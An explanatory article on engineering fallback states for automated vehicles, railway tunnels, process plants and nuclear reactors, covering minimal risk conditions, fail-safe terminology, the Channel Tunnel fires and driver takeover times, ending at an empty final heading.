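# Designing for minimal-risk fallback states instead of human takeover

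## What a fallback state is and how it replaces a human backup

A fallback is what an automated system does when it can no longer do its normal task safely, because a part has failed or because the situation is outside what its designers planned for. One kind is a human takeover, in which a person takes control while the task is still running, as when a driver takes the wheel back from a car's automation. In other fallbacks, the system shuts down, stops, or keeps working in a reduced form without needing anyone at that moment. Railways and process plants have relied on this second approach for generations. Developers of driverless vehicles now rely on it too, since their vehicles may carry no one who can drive.

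SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, provides the usual vocabulary for automated vehicles and sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 3 system does all of the driving within its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed for, while a person stays ready to take over. In one of the document's examples, a Level 3 car loses a radar and can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. It alerts the person in the driver's seat, slows down, and keeps driving for several seconds while that person gets ready to take control. A Level 4 system must respond to such a failure without relying on a person. In a second example, a driverless vehicle in a city centre turns on its hazard flashers, moves to the road shoulder, parks, and summons emergency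 assistance.

SAE International's definition of fallback covers responses by both a person and the automated system. A person may either keep driving or stop the vehicle, while the system can only bring it to a minimal risk condition (MRC), a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, gives an ISO definition with the same structure. The driving that takes the vehicle to its MRC is called the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), and it varies with the vehicle and the fault. In the examples from FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), a motorway car with a minor sensor fault pulls onto the hard shoulder and brakes gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser rangefinder) stops where it is.

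Whether a system has a human backup or a designed fallback depends on whether its design relies on a person to take over. Some Level 3 cars can pull over by themselves when the shoulder is clear, but they remain Level 3 because a person still has to take over when it isn't. A Level 4 vehicle may let someone on board take over, but it must handle the situation itself if nobody does, and its designers may block takeover to reduce the risk of a crash.

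SAE International also describes a last resort beneath both, the failure mitigation strategy. If a Level 3 user never responds, or a catastrophe disables the automation altogether, a separate vehicle function brakes the car to a controlled stop in its path. That doesn't count as reaching a minimal risk condition (MRC), so whether a car stopped in its lane with its hazard lights on is in an MRC depends on which system stopped it.

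### Why a minimal risk condition may not be a safe state

A minimal-risk state is the least risky of the options still open, but it is safe only if its risk also meets a fixed standard. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, define a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk", where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. They assume a threshold below which people accept the risk and above which the system is unsafe.

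The minimal risk condition is the lowest-risk state that a vehicle can still reach after a fault. It is a safe state only if its risk is also no greater than the accepted threshold, and every reachable state may exceed that threshold.

Kröger and Brettin (2026) point out in *Automated vehicles* that engineers do not usually regard a stop in a live motorway lane as safe, even when it was the least risky option available. Stopping on a hard shoulder is normally better, but the risk there can also exceed the acceptable threshold, and a spot that was acceptable at first may become dangerous as the surrounding traffic changes. A remote operator may then have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable place and moving it at an unacceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin suggest narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude roads where the vehicle's fallback would leave it at unacceptable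 risk, even if it can drive well on them.

The manoeuvre can also be unsafe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier simulations by some of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car lost its radio link on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The researchers varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that, on their assumptions, this fallback was unsafe. In their view, a stop that ignores the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if the car happens to end up in a good place.

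Official texts use these terms inconsistently. Stolte and colleagues found that a draft of ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard, equated the safe state with the minimal risk condition (MRC), while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 kept them apart. Brettin and colleagues quote a definition from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) in which the manoeuvre ends "in a safe condition". This wording assumes that the final condition is safe, which still has to be shown.

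The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. Manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026), which is the threshold sense of "safe". The UN texts use a more modest term for the stop itself, *mitigated* risk condition. According to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, and the rules do not otherwise fix the end state. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal on what manufacturers have to report, shows that a vehicle can reach this condition in an unsafe location. Its draft text does not require manufacturers to report such cases, nor does it define an unsafe location.

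There is also a circularity, described in a 2022 post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. If the minimal risk condition (MRC) is whatever state the automation can reach in the circumstances, then any system that manages to stop has reached it. But reaching an MRC without human help is what makes a system Level 4, so a car that can only brake in its own lane would qualify as Level 4, and Level 3 would no longer exist as a category.

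The post answers by distinguishing two kinds of MRC. The *attainable* MRC accounts for every limit, including the automation's. The *expected* MRC accounts for the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings, but not the automation's. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, stopping in the lane may be both the attainable and the expected MRC. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may be unable to tell whether its path to the shoulder is clear. The attainable MRC is then stopping in the lane, but the expected MRC is stopping on the shoulder, and the automation has failed.

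This gives designers a standard that they cannot lower by fitting fewer sensors. One drawback, acknowledged in the post, is that someone has to decide where the automation ends and the vehicle begins, such as whether a brake actuator counts as part of the automation. The standard also does not replace the threshold, because the car with the broken driveshaft meets the standard while still standing in traffic.

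### What remains of the function after a fault

A machine can keep risk below the threshold by stopping or by continuing to operate, though for some of its parts continuing is the only way. Stolte and colleagues reviewed the automotive literature and found that engineers use terms like "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" in overlapping senses, often without defining them. Some writers, for instance, call a system fail-operational if it maintains a minimal level of service.

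Their own scheme assesses a system under a particular combination of faults, f, by whether it can stay in a safe state, whether it still provides its function, and how well it does so. They combine the first two criteria into a single value, o(f), which is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state without providing it, and −1 otherwise. If the system still provides its function, they compare its available performance, p<sub>a</sub>, with its nominal performance, p<sub>nom</sub>, which is the performance expected without faults.

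| Term | After the fault | Condition | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Safe, with the function at full nominal performance | o = 1, p<sub>a</sub> ≥ p<sub>nom</sub> | A mains smoke alarm that runs on its backup battery during a power cut |
| Fail-degraded | Safe, with the function at reduced performance | o = 1, p<sub>a</sub> < p<sub>nom</sub> | A car engine in "limp-home" mode, which allows the trip to continue slowly |
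| Fail-safe | Safe, in a defined condition, without the function | o = 0 | A kettle with a stuck switch, whose cut-out turns off the heater when it boils dry |
| Fail-unsafe | No safe state | o = −1 | A battery smoke alarm whose cell dies without a warning |

Engineers often describe a part that produces no output after a fault as *fail-silent*. Silence makes a kettle harmless but a smoke alarm useless, so knowing that a part is fail-silent isn't enough to tell whether anyone is safe. Stolte and colleagues leave the term out of their scheme, partly because other writers do not separate it clearly from fail-safe. They also observe that when a system should always be active, a sudden lack of output is itself informative.

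Their steering example shows how the answer depends on whether one considers a single component or the whole car. In a steer-by-wire car, no mechanical linkage joins the steering wheel to the road wheels. Two electric motors, A and B, push on the same steering rack, and their torques add up. When motor A develops a fault, a protective mechanism stops it from producing torque. Taken alone, motor A is now fail-safe (or fail-silent, in the older vocabulary) because it no longer performs its function but does not work against motor B. The car, however, is still moving and must still be steered.

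Whether it can do so depends on motor B. Suppose the car needs up to 10 units of torque in either direction. If B can supply all 10, the steering is fail-operational, and the driver or the automation can continue as before. If B can supply only 6, but that is enough to drive safely with some restrictions, the steering is fail-degraded. If 6 is not enough, the steering is fail-unsafe, even though motor A behaved as designed. Full performance after the fault therefore requires capacity that the car did not need before it, and that extra capacity costs money.

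The same reasoning also allows a vehicle to be safe as a whole when one of its parts is unsafe. Stolte and colleagues describe an automated vehicle in which the normal driving software continually prepares an emergency path and a maximum speed along it. A separate system, Safe Halt, has its own obstacle detection and can follow that path to a stop. If the normal software fails so badly that it can't keep the vehicle safe, it scores −1, but the vehicle as a whole can still score 0 because Safe Halt takes over the stopping. This requires the component that switches between the two systems to be fail-operational, and the place where the vehicle stops to be a safe state. The researchers assume the second condition in their example and note that proving it for a given ODD needs further research.

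Each of these labels applies to a machine only for a stated combination of faults, and one combination that the designers missed is enough to invalidate a claim about the entire system. The number of combinations grows quickly, so 20 distinct faults, each present or absent, produce more than a million. Engineers commonly assume that only one fault occurs at a time. This makes the task manageable, but the resulting claim doesn't cover faults that occur together. Stolte and colleagues also doubt whether faults in real, complex systems divide up so neatly, and as of 2021 nobody had tried their definitions in series production. The scheme is most useful for making designers specify the fault, the function and the level of performance before they call anything fail-safe.

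### The railway air brake

The basic idea is much older than the vocabulary. George Westinghouse's first air brake, from 1869, sent compressed air along the train to apply the brakes, so a burst hose left carriages without brakes. In his automatic brake of the early 1870s, air pressure in a pipe running the length of the train holds the brakes off instead, and each carriage carries its own reservoir of compressed air. When the pressure in the pipe drops, a valve on each carriage feeds air from the reservoir into the brake cylinder. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. If a hose splits or a carriage breaks loose, the air escapes and the brakes come on, even if no one has noticed the fault.

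Here the loss of energy produces the safe action. Truck brakes work on the same principle, but with springs instead of the reservoir. Some valves in chemical plants also work this way, moving to their safe position when the power fails.

The air brake has limits that later fallback designs share. It protects only against faults that release the air. If someone closes a valve partway along the pipe, pressure stays trapped behind it and holds the brakes off in every carriage beyond. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose usage Stolte and colleagues also review, accordingly treats a component as fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation. The reservoirs also leak over time, so a train left standing needs handbrakes. Stopping works well on a railway largely because signals hold the next train back, but a car stopped in a motorway lane has no comparable protection.

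### The order of the design work

A designer therefore has to start by identifying a state that the system can reach from any situation in which the fault might occur, and whose risk stays below the threshold. Some systems have no such state. The designer then has to determine how long the system must operate without help, either until it reaches that state or until a person can realistically take over. Those two answers determine whether the designer must build a shutdown, a stop or continued operation, and which sensors, power supplies and actuators must keep working after the fault to carry it out.

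Designers and regulators have neglected how a vehicle leaves a minimal risk condition (MRC). Kröger and Brettin found that existing rules and standards cover the manoeuvre and the stop but contain no detailed specifications for what follows, especially when the fault persists. One standard, ISO 23793-1, does require human interaction before a vehicle resumes operation after an MRC. So although the design removes the human from the first seconds of the emergency, a person still has to work out from camera images and fault reports whether the stopped car can drive on.

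## How to tell whether a safe fallback state exists

Whether a system has a safe state depends on what has gone wrong and what the system is doing at the time. A designer can test a candidate state with five questions, asked separately for each hazard and each operating mode:

1. Is the risk in this state acceptable without further active control?
2. Can the system reach it with what still works after the fault?
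3. Can the system reach it in time?
4. Does it stay safe until help comes?
5. Is it still safe for others, and when many units enter it together?

A "no" to any question rules the state out for that combination of hazard and mode, though it may pass for another. A system needs at least one safe state for each combination, but it can use different states for different combinations. A single fallback for every case has the advantage that the system can use it without knowing exactly what is wrong. With several fallbacks, some part of the system has to pick the right one, and that part must also keep working despite the fault.

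*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university text on protective systems, uses a car airbag to show that a system may have no single state that is safe in every scenario. The airbag's safe state is to release, but a release during ordinary driving can make the driver lose control. In such cases, Lundteigen advises choosing the state that suits the most critical operating mode. For an airbag, that mode is a crash, so the designer accepts some risk from false releases.

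### Whether the state holds by itself

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes between passive and active protective actions. Isolating a plant or cutting its power is passive, while emergency cooling is active because it must be kept running for the plant to stay safe. Active protection depends heavily on electricity, compressed air or cooling water, and losing one of these can disable several protections at once. HSE therefore treats those supplies as part of the protective system and expects tests to show that any reserves are large enough.

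A state that relies on a running pump fails the first question. It may still be the best one available, but the designer has to count the pump, its power supply and its water as parts of the fallback.

One way to check is to ask whether the system would stay safe with no power and nobody present. Lundteigen describes how, in the most severe emergencies at an oil and gas facility, the shutdown system eventually disconnects even the batteries so that nothing electrical can ignite a gas leak. At a nuclear plant, the fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the plant still needs cooling, which a total loss of power could stop.

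### Whether the system can get there in time

A fallback works only if it finishes before the fault does harm:

*detection time + decision time + action time < time from fault to harm*

Plant engineers use the term process safety time for the time from a fault until a dangerous event could occur if no protection acted. Car engineers call it the fault-tolerant time interval. The designer has to compare the slowest plausible response with the shortest plausible time to harm, because averages would hide cases where the response comes too late.

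Suppose a fault makes the pressure in a vessel climb from 10 bar by half a bar per second, and the vessel may burst at 40 bar. The time from fault to harm is 60 seconds. If the protective system trips at 25 bar, detection takes 30 seconds. The logic takes another 2 seconds and the valve takes 10 to close, so the whole response takes 42 seconds. Suppose the operator then raises the trip point to 36 bar because the plant keeps shutting down needlessly. Detection now takes 52 seconds and the whole response takes 64, which is 4 seconds too long, even though every component works as before.

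A fault may leave too little time to reach a safe state, and it may also remove the means of getting there. Engineers describe the remaining options in terms of reachability. Let S be the set of safe states, f the fault, and T the time from fault to harm, minus the time already spent on detection and decision. R<sub>f</sub>(S, T) is the set of states from which the system can enter S within time T, using only what still works after f and doing no unacceptable harm on the way. The fallback is available only if the system is still inside R<sub>f</sub>(S, T) when it begins the fallback. A designer has to show this for every situation in which the fault could occur.

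A system can reach fewer fallback states when it loses capability, and a moving system can also lose access to them by continuing to move. Suppose a train travelling at 100 km/h has to stop at a particular point 2 km ahead. If its brakes reduce its speed by 0.5 metres per second every second, it needs about 770 metres to stop, which leaves 44 seconds to detect the problem and decide to brake. If a fault halves the braking, the train needs about 1,540 metres, which leaves only 16 seconds. If it starts braking any later, it will overshoot that point and, unless it can reverse, will need another place to stop.

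A lorry shuttle missed its stopping place in the Channel Tunnel in January 2015. *Fire on board a freight shuttle in the Channel Tunnel*, from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, traces the fire to a lorry aerial that came too close to the overhead wires at 12:00 and caused an electrical arc. The fire smouldered unnoticed until alarms went off at about 12:23. By then the train was about 1 km short of a firefighting station, according to *Eurotunnel english summary*, from the French investigators BEA-TT. These SAFE stations are stretches of tunnel about 870 metres long with a water-mist system that can control a fire on a stationary train, according to the investigation update *Channel Tunnel fire*.

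RAIB found that the driver still had at least another minute and a half in which to stop at the station, but the control centre took too long to gather the information needed for a decision. The train came to rest 1,000 metres beyond the station, which was the last on the route. Reynolds (2016), in *Channel Tunnel fire investigation recommendations*, notes that the operator's safety rules forbid reversing a train back to a station.

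Detection took 23 minutes and accounted for most of the lost time. The train stopped about three minutes after the alarm. Faster controllers would have helped, but so would having someone look at the train after the first power failure at 12:00, when security footage already appeared to show smoke in the lorry's cab.

### Whether it stays safe, and for whom

Once the system reaches the fallback state, that state has to stay safe until help arrives. A state can pass the first three questions and still become dangerous after an hour, for instance because a battery runs down. The designer therefore needs to estimate how late help might be. In the 2015 fire, all 42 people on board were in the separate service tunnel within 15 minutes of the stop, but they took about two more hours to reach the French terminal, and firefighting began only three and a half hours after the train stopped.

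Stolte and colleagues argue that to judge whether a safe state is suitable, engineers must also consider neighbouring systems. When an automated vehicle pulls over, for instance, other road users may have to adapt.

Testing one vehicle won't show what happens if a shared fault, such as a lost data connection, stops a hundred of them in the same streets. The designer also has to work out what could send many units into the fallback at once, and whether there is room for them where they stop.

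### Four classes of system

The answers sort systems into four classes, based on how much must keep working after the fault. The examples come from Lundteigen's list of typical safe states by industry, but the classification is not Lundteigen's.

| Class | Examples from Lundteigen's list | What must survive the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Safe to stop anywhere | Oil and gas facility: shut down | The means of stopping |
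| Safe to stop only in certain places or at certain steps | Some chemical processes: continue until a particular reaction is complete. Ship: drop anchor | Normal operation until the next suitable place or step |
| Safe only after continuing to a destination | Aircraft: fly to the nearest defined airport. Ship: sail to the nearest port on reduced engine power | The main function, for the longest journey to a destination |
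| Never safe without active control | Nuclear plant: keep the cooling water running | The control function, for as long as the hazard lasts |

The ship appears twice because the class depends on both the system and its situation. A ship can drop anchor in shallow water, but in mid-ocean it has to keep going. Chemical plants also vary, since many can shut down immediately while others must finish a reaction to prevent a runaway. The airbag doesn't fit the table because its safe state is a momentary protective action, not a condition the car can remain in.

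If a designer wrongly classifies an aircraft-like system as one that can stop anywhere, the automatic stop itself becomes the hazard. The opposite mistake costs money, because the designer pays for spare engines, power supplies or computers to continue a task that the system could have safely abandoned.

### A passenger train on fire in a tunnel

Stopping is the standard safe state for a train, but a fire in a tunnel is an exception. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1303/2014*, which covers railway tunnels, a train with a defect that could affect its running should stop before it enters. If an incident happens inside the tunnel, the train should drive out, or at least continue to the next "evacuation and rescue point". The safe fallback can therefore change from stopping to continuing within a few hundred metres.

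An immediate stop fails on the first question. The brakes hold the train still, but the fire keeps burning, and passengers have to walk through a smoky tube along a path that may be only 0.8 metres wide. At an evacuation point, they can step off the train towards a safe area, and firefighters have a water supply. The train may still burn there, so the designer has to judge the state of the passengers in the safe area rather than the train's.

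A train can reach that place only if its engine and brakes withstand the fire. The EU's rolling-stock regulation (EUR-Lex, 2025) divides passenger trains into two categories and allows Category B trains to use tunnels of any length. Their manufacturers must show that traction and braking keep working for 15 minutes at 80 km/h or more during a specified type of fire. In 15 minutes at 80 km/h, a train covers 20 km, the greatest distance that the tunnel regulation allows between evacuation points for these trains. Bane NOR, Norway's railway infrastructure manager, likewise assumes that trains can drive out of a 20 km tunnel with a fire on board.

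For category A trains, the manufacturer only has to show that the brakes work for 4 minutes. These trains may run only where the tunnels, or the gaps between evacuation points, are no longer than 5 km. Covering 5 km in 4 minutes requires an average speed of 75 km/h, and since the rule doesn't require traction to survive a fire, the train may have to coast.

The time condition leaves little margin in the worst case. A category B train that has just passed one evacuation point and runs at exactly 80 km/h needs the full 15 minutes to reach the next. Its fire barriers have to last at least 15 minutes, counted from the start of the fire, not the alarm. The regulation then allows three minutes for passengers to get out. A train running at 120 km/h would reach the next point in 10 minutes, which leaves more margin.

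The requirement also doesn't cover every fire. According to the scope of the European standard *Requirements for running capability in case of fire on board*, the tunnel rules demand running capability only for fires in technical areas and equipment. The standard itself sets no requirements for some fires because they are too exceptional. A train that meets the rule can pass the second and third questions for a transformer fire but fail them for a large fire in passengers' luggage.

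For the fourth question, the tunnel regulation distinguishes a *safe area*, where people can survive temporarily, from a *final place of safety*, where the incident can no longer affect them. The safe area has to remain survivable until everyone has left it. An unplanned stop elsewhere can become dangerous even without a fire, because passengers may panic and climb out into the tunnel if it lasts more than 10 minutes.

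People on trains behind the burning one may be carried into its smoke, so controllers have to stop those trains or get them out. The regulation requires each safe area to be sized for the maximum capacity of the trains planned for the line, so it might be too small if two full trains needed it at once.

### The 1996 Channel Tunnel fire

The safety of keeping a burning train running until it leaves a tunnel depends on how likely it is to get out. Eurotunnel, which operates the Channel Tunnel, originally applied this policy to its lorry shuttles, which carry lorries on semi-open wagons and the lorry drivers in a separate coach. RAIB's *Fire on HGV shuttle in the Channel Tunnel* (2007), a report on a later fire, also describes one on 18 November 1996. Security guards saw a fire on a shuttle as it entered the tunnel from France, and the control centre told the train driver that the train would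 go to an emergency siding on the British side. Eight minutes after the train entered the tunnel, a stop warning appeared on the train driver's desk, and the driver stopped.

The overhead power then failed, according to *Chunnel staff at fault over train fire* (Ramesh, 1997). *An analysis of the 1996 Channel Tunnel fire* (Santos-Reyes and Beard, 2017) puts the stopping point about 19 km from the French entrance. The train still had more than 30 km to go, which would have taken at least 18 minutes at the 100 km/h limit controllers had imposed.

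Richard Hope reported in *Railway Gazette* in 1997 that the coach had stopped opposite a door to the service tunnel, but the crew couldn't tell through the smoke which door it was. Controllers also set the ventilation fans wrongly at first. The 34 people on board waited more than 20 minutes to get out. None had serious injuries, although Ramesh reported that 30 drivers needed hospital treatment.

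The plan failed on the second question. A stop warning, a broken brake line and a loss of overhead power all tend to halt a train, which is the right response almost everywhere else. Lundteigen's principle is that each protective device must have the same safe state as the equipment it protects. Here the devices led to a stop when the train needed to keep moving.

The fallback for trains in the parallel tunnel also interfered with the rescue. They drove out at 100 km/h instead of slowing near the crossover between the two tunnels. According to Hope, the resulting air pressure helped keep a large door there from closing fully, which delayed full use of the fans meant to clear the smoke.

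The Channel Tunnel Safety Authority, which investigated, told Eurotunnel to abandon the drive-through policy for lorry shuttles. Its list of failures to consider, reproduced by RAIB, includes the size of the fire when the train eventually stops, planned or not. A train that tries to run on and fails has a bigger fire and no choice of stopping place. If q is the chance that the train breaks down on the way, running on makes sense only when

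*(1 − q) × risk after arriving + q × risk of a late, unplanned stop < risk of stopping now*

For a lorry shuttle, q was hard to keep low. The designers originally planned enclosed wagons that could contain a fire, but these would have been so heavy that the shuttles could have carried lorries of only about 35 tonnes without exceeding the track's weight limit. The European limit for lorries was 44 tonnes, so Eurotunnel chose open wagons. The tunnel's passenger trains had to be able to drive out with a fire on board. RAIB lists the measures for this, including two locomotives that can each haul the whole train and wagons that can contain a fire for 30 minutes. A passenger train with a fire on board should therefore keep going, while a lorry shuttle should stop beside an exit.

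The stopping policy worked in August 2006, when another lorry caught fire. All 34 people were in the service tunnel within ten minutes of the stop, and no one was injured. But the fire damaged only about 10 metres of tunnel lining, so it was a milder test than the 1996 fire.

### When no state passes

If every candidate state fails at least one question, the designer can restrict where or when the system operates, for example by keeping category A trains out of long tunnels. Sometimes a system loses its safe state while in service. The Independent reported that fumes from a diesel vehicle filled the Channel Tunnel's service tunnel, the refuge for passengers in an emergency. HSE said that Eurotunnel should have suspended all trains, but Eurotunnel's rules did not cover the loss of the refuge, and it ran a normal night service. An operator should therefore monitor whether the safe state is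 still available, as it monitors the brakes, and start no new trips when it is not.

Designers can also change the process or its surroundings so that a safe state exists. A chemical plant might hold a smaller amount of reactive material at a time. Eurotunnel added places for trains to stop. After the 1996 fire, it rejected new enclosed wagons, which Hope estimated would cost nearly £1 billion including lost revenue. It proposed six fire-suppression stations in each running tunnel instead, and eventually built two in each. According to Reynolds, these cost €20 million and were ready in 2010. The 2015 train missed both stations on its route, so Eurotunnel also changed its procedure. When the overhead power trips at the tunnel entrance, a shuttle with open-topped wagons now has to stop at the first station for inspection, even if nobody has confirmed a fire.

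The remaining option is to build the system to keep working after the fault, as with the passenger trains' second locomotive. This is usually expensive because the spare equipment has to survive whatever disabled the original. On an aircraft, the spare equipment has to last until landing. A reactor's cooling has to last much longer, and restricting operation won't help once the fuel is hot.

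## How long the system must cope before a person is counted on

Even a system that reaches a safe state by itself will eventually need someone to repair, restart or tow it. The designer must decide how long it has to cope before then. Nuclear engineers call this the grace period, the time after a fault during which they assume that nobody takes any helpful action. Operators may act sooner if they can, but the safety analysis does not rely on their doing so.

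A person, like an automatic system, needs time to detect a fault, decide what to do and act, and the action then needs time to take effect. The grace period has to be long enough for all of this, even when the person is as slow as can realistically be expected. If harm could occur before the period ends, the protection against it has to be automatic. The pressure vessel in the previous section may burst 60 seconds after a fault, which is too soon for an operator who needs several minutes to work out what is happening.

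### Waiting times in different industries

| Setting | Usual figure | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping car under UN rules | 10 seconds | The shortest time the car waits for an unresponsive driver before it begins to stop, unless a severe failure occurs |
| Alarm in a process plant | About 10 minutes or more | The time an operator must have before analysts count on the response |
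| Nuclear plant | About 30 minutes | The time the plant must stay safe without operator action |
| Reactor with passive cooling | 72 hours | The time the reactor must stay safe without operator action or mains power |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. A nuclear designer assumes that the operators do nothing for half an hour, even though they are in the control room. The car gives the driver 10 seconds to take over, and it can still stop if the driver never responds.

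*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else. It originally capped their speed at 60 km/h and now allows 130 km/h. The UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* lists 57 parties to the regulation, which took effect in January 2021.

When the system can't continue, it issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over. It keeps driving in the meantime, and within 4 seconds it must escalate the demand with a warning the driver can feel. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. It turns on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Systems approved for more than 60 km/h must also be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example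 to reach a hard shoulder.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in the 10 seconds after a takeover demand. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres, so the car needs at least 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre to stop. At 60 km/h, it needs 14 seconds and about 200 metres. Gentler braking or a lane change makes the distance longer.

The system therefore can't wait for the driver when a fast car is 200 metres from an obstacle. The regulation requires it to stop the car by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any operating speed. For an event that is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the takeover demand early enough to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond.

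The 10 seconds also depend on the automation still working well enough to drive. After a severe failure, the manoeuvre may start at once, and manufacturers must declare which failures have this effect. The wait can be much longer if the driver falls asleep. The monitoring system may take up to 30 seconds to classify the driver as unavailable, and a warning may then run for 15 seconds before the transition demand starts. With the 10 seconds added, the car could drive for 55 seconds, or almost 2 km at 130 km/h, before it began to stop.

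The UN rules adopted in June 2026 also cover vehicles that can operate without a fallback user, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) describes the drafts as relying more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. Manufacturers will probably have to justify their own waiting times more often, rather than adopt a number from a regulation.

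### When an operator counts as protection

Process plants do count on people, but assume they will sometimes fail. Their engineers use layer-of-protection analysis to estimate how often a hazard will get past every protection. They multiply the yearly frequency of the initial fault by each independent layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it doesn't work when needed. Suppose cooling fails once in 10 years, the operator fails to respond correctly to the alarm 1 time in 10, and a relief valve fails 1 time in 100. The accident would then happen about once in 10,000 years.

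HSE gives 1 in 10 as the typical failure rate for an operator in a well-designed system. It accepts that 1 in 100 may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and regular checks on all of them. Analysts commonly count on an operator only if the operator has at least 10 minutes to respond, and they want longer if the operator must first diagnose the problem.

If a company claims a failure rate better than 1 in 10, HSE treats the alarm and the operator together as a safety-related system that must meet a formal reliability standard. Its guidance calls for an alarm that is independent of the normal control system and stays visible while active. The operator needs training in a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same. An operator working under these conditions does much the same job as an automatic trip, and the ability to improvise does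 not count towards the claimed reliability.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If the same stuck sensor disables the cooling control and silences the alarm, the operator never learns of the fault. In the example, the accident would then happen about once in 1,000 years.

Nuclear designers commonly assume that operators will take no action in the control room for 30 minutes, and often none elsewhere on the site for an hour. Older designs often assumed shorter times. The wait gives people time to respond and reduces the pressure to act before they understand the fault, but it can't stop them from intervening early and making a mistake. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but operators cut back the flow within the first five minutes because a misleading level reading suggested there was too much water, and part of the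 core melted.

Westinghouse claims that the emergency cooling in its AP1000 reactor can work for 72 hours without human action. The cooling relies on gravity and natural circulation instead of powered pumps, but after 72 hours someone has to replenish the water. The claim is based on calculations and scaled tests. The 72 hours are only useful if a crew can reach the site with equipment in that time, perhaps after the same earthquake or flood that caused the emergency.

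### How quickly drivers take over

Ten seconds looks long compared with the average driver's response time. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. They measured the time from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of 520 average times from these studies was 2.72 seconds.

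The individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which fits a wider pattern of drivers taking longer when they have more time. In direct comparisons, a longer time budget added 1.35 seconds on average and holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over.

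Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found no agreed takeover time that applies to every situation. They also calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. That average is only a loose guide to how quickly ordinary users would respond, because test drivers supervising a prototype are likely to be more alert than a commuter watching a film.

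Studies disagree about whether some factors slow takeovers or speed them up. Zhang and colleagues found that surrounding traffic delayed takeovers by about half a second, but *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, associates heavier traffic with faster takeovers.

A designer can't set the waiting time from these averages, because the crashes come from the slowest drivers. Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning most are short but a few are very long. One experiment in Liang and colleagues' review found that older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a symmetrical bell curve, about 1 driver in 1,000 would need more than 10 seconds. If they followed a lognormal curve, a common right-skewed shape, with the same average and standard deviation, about 12 in 1,000 would.

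Even that may be too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues note that the reported averages leave out participants who never responded, and that accidents may come from extreme cases such as a sleeping driver. They caution against using their analysis to decide how much time is safe.

Timing in these studies also ends too early for a designer's purposes. Researchers often record a takeover when the steering wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved 10% of its travel. A driver can do either without understanding the traffic, and some of the fastest responses were hazardous swerves or hard braking.

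This helps explain why researchers recommend time budgets much longer than the average response time. In a 2024 experiment at 60 km/h, the average takeover time stayed below 3.5 seconds whether drivers had 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds, yet the researchers recommended 15. Liang and colleagues compared several experiments and found recommendations ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the recommended budgets left about 6 seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, for a total close to the UN's 10 seconds.

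One proposal is to replace the fixed time budget with a prediction of how long this driver will need in this situation, plus a buffer. If every driver were given more time instead, they might take a very early request for a false alarm. But a car can offer an adaptive budget only if it detects the problem early enough. After a sudden fault, the driver gets whatever time is left, so the car still needs to be able to stop automatically.

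Even if only a small share of drivers respond too slowly, a large fleet can make many automatic stops. If a fleet issues 50,000 transition demands a day and 1% of drivers fail to respond in time, it will make 500 automatic stops a day. The manufacturer then has to treat these stops as part of normal operation and make them safe enough to happen that often.

### The argument between automatic fallback and human backup

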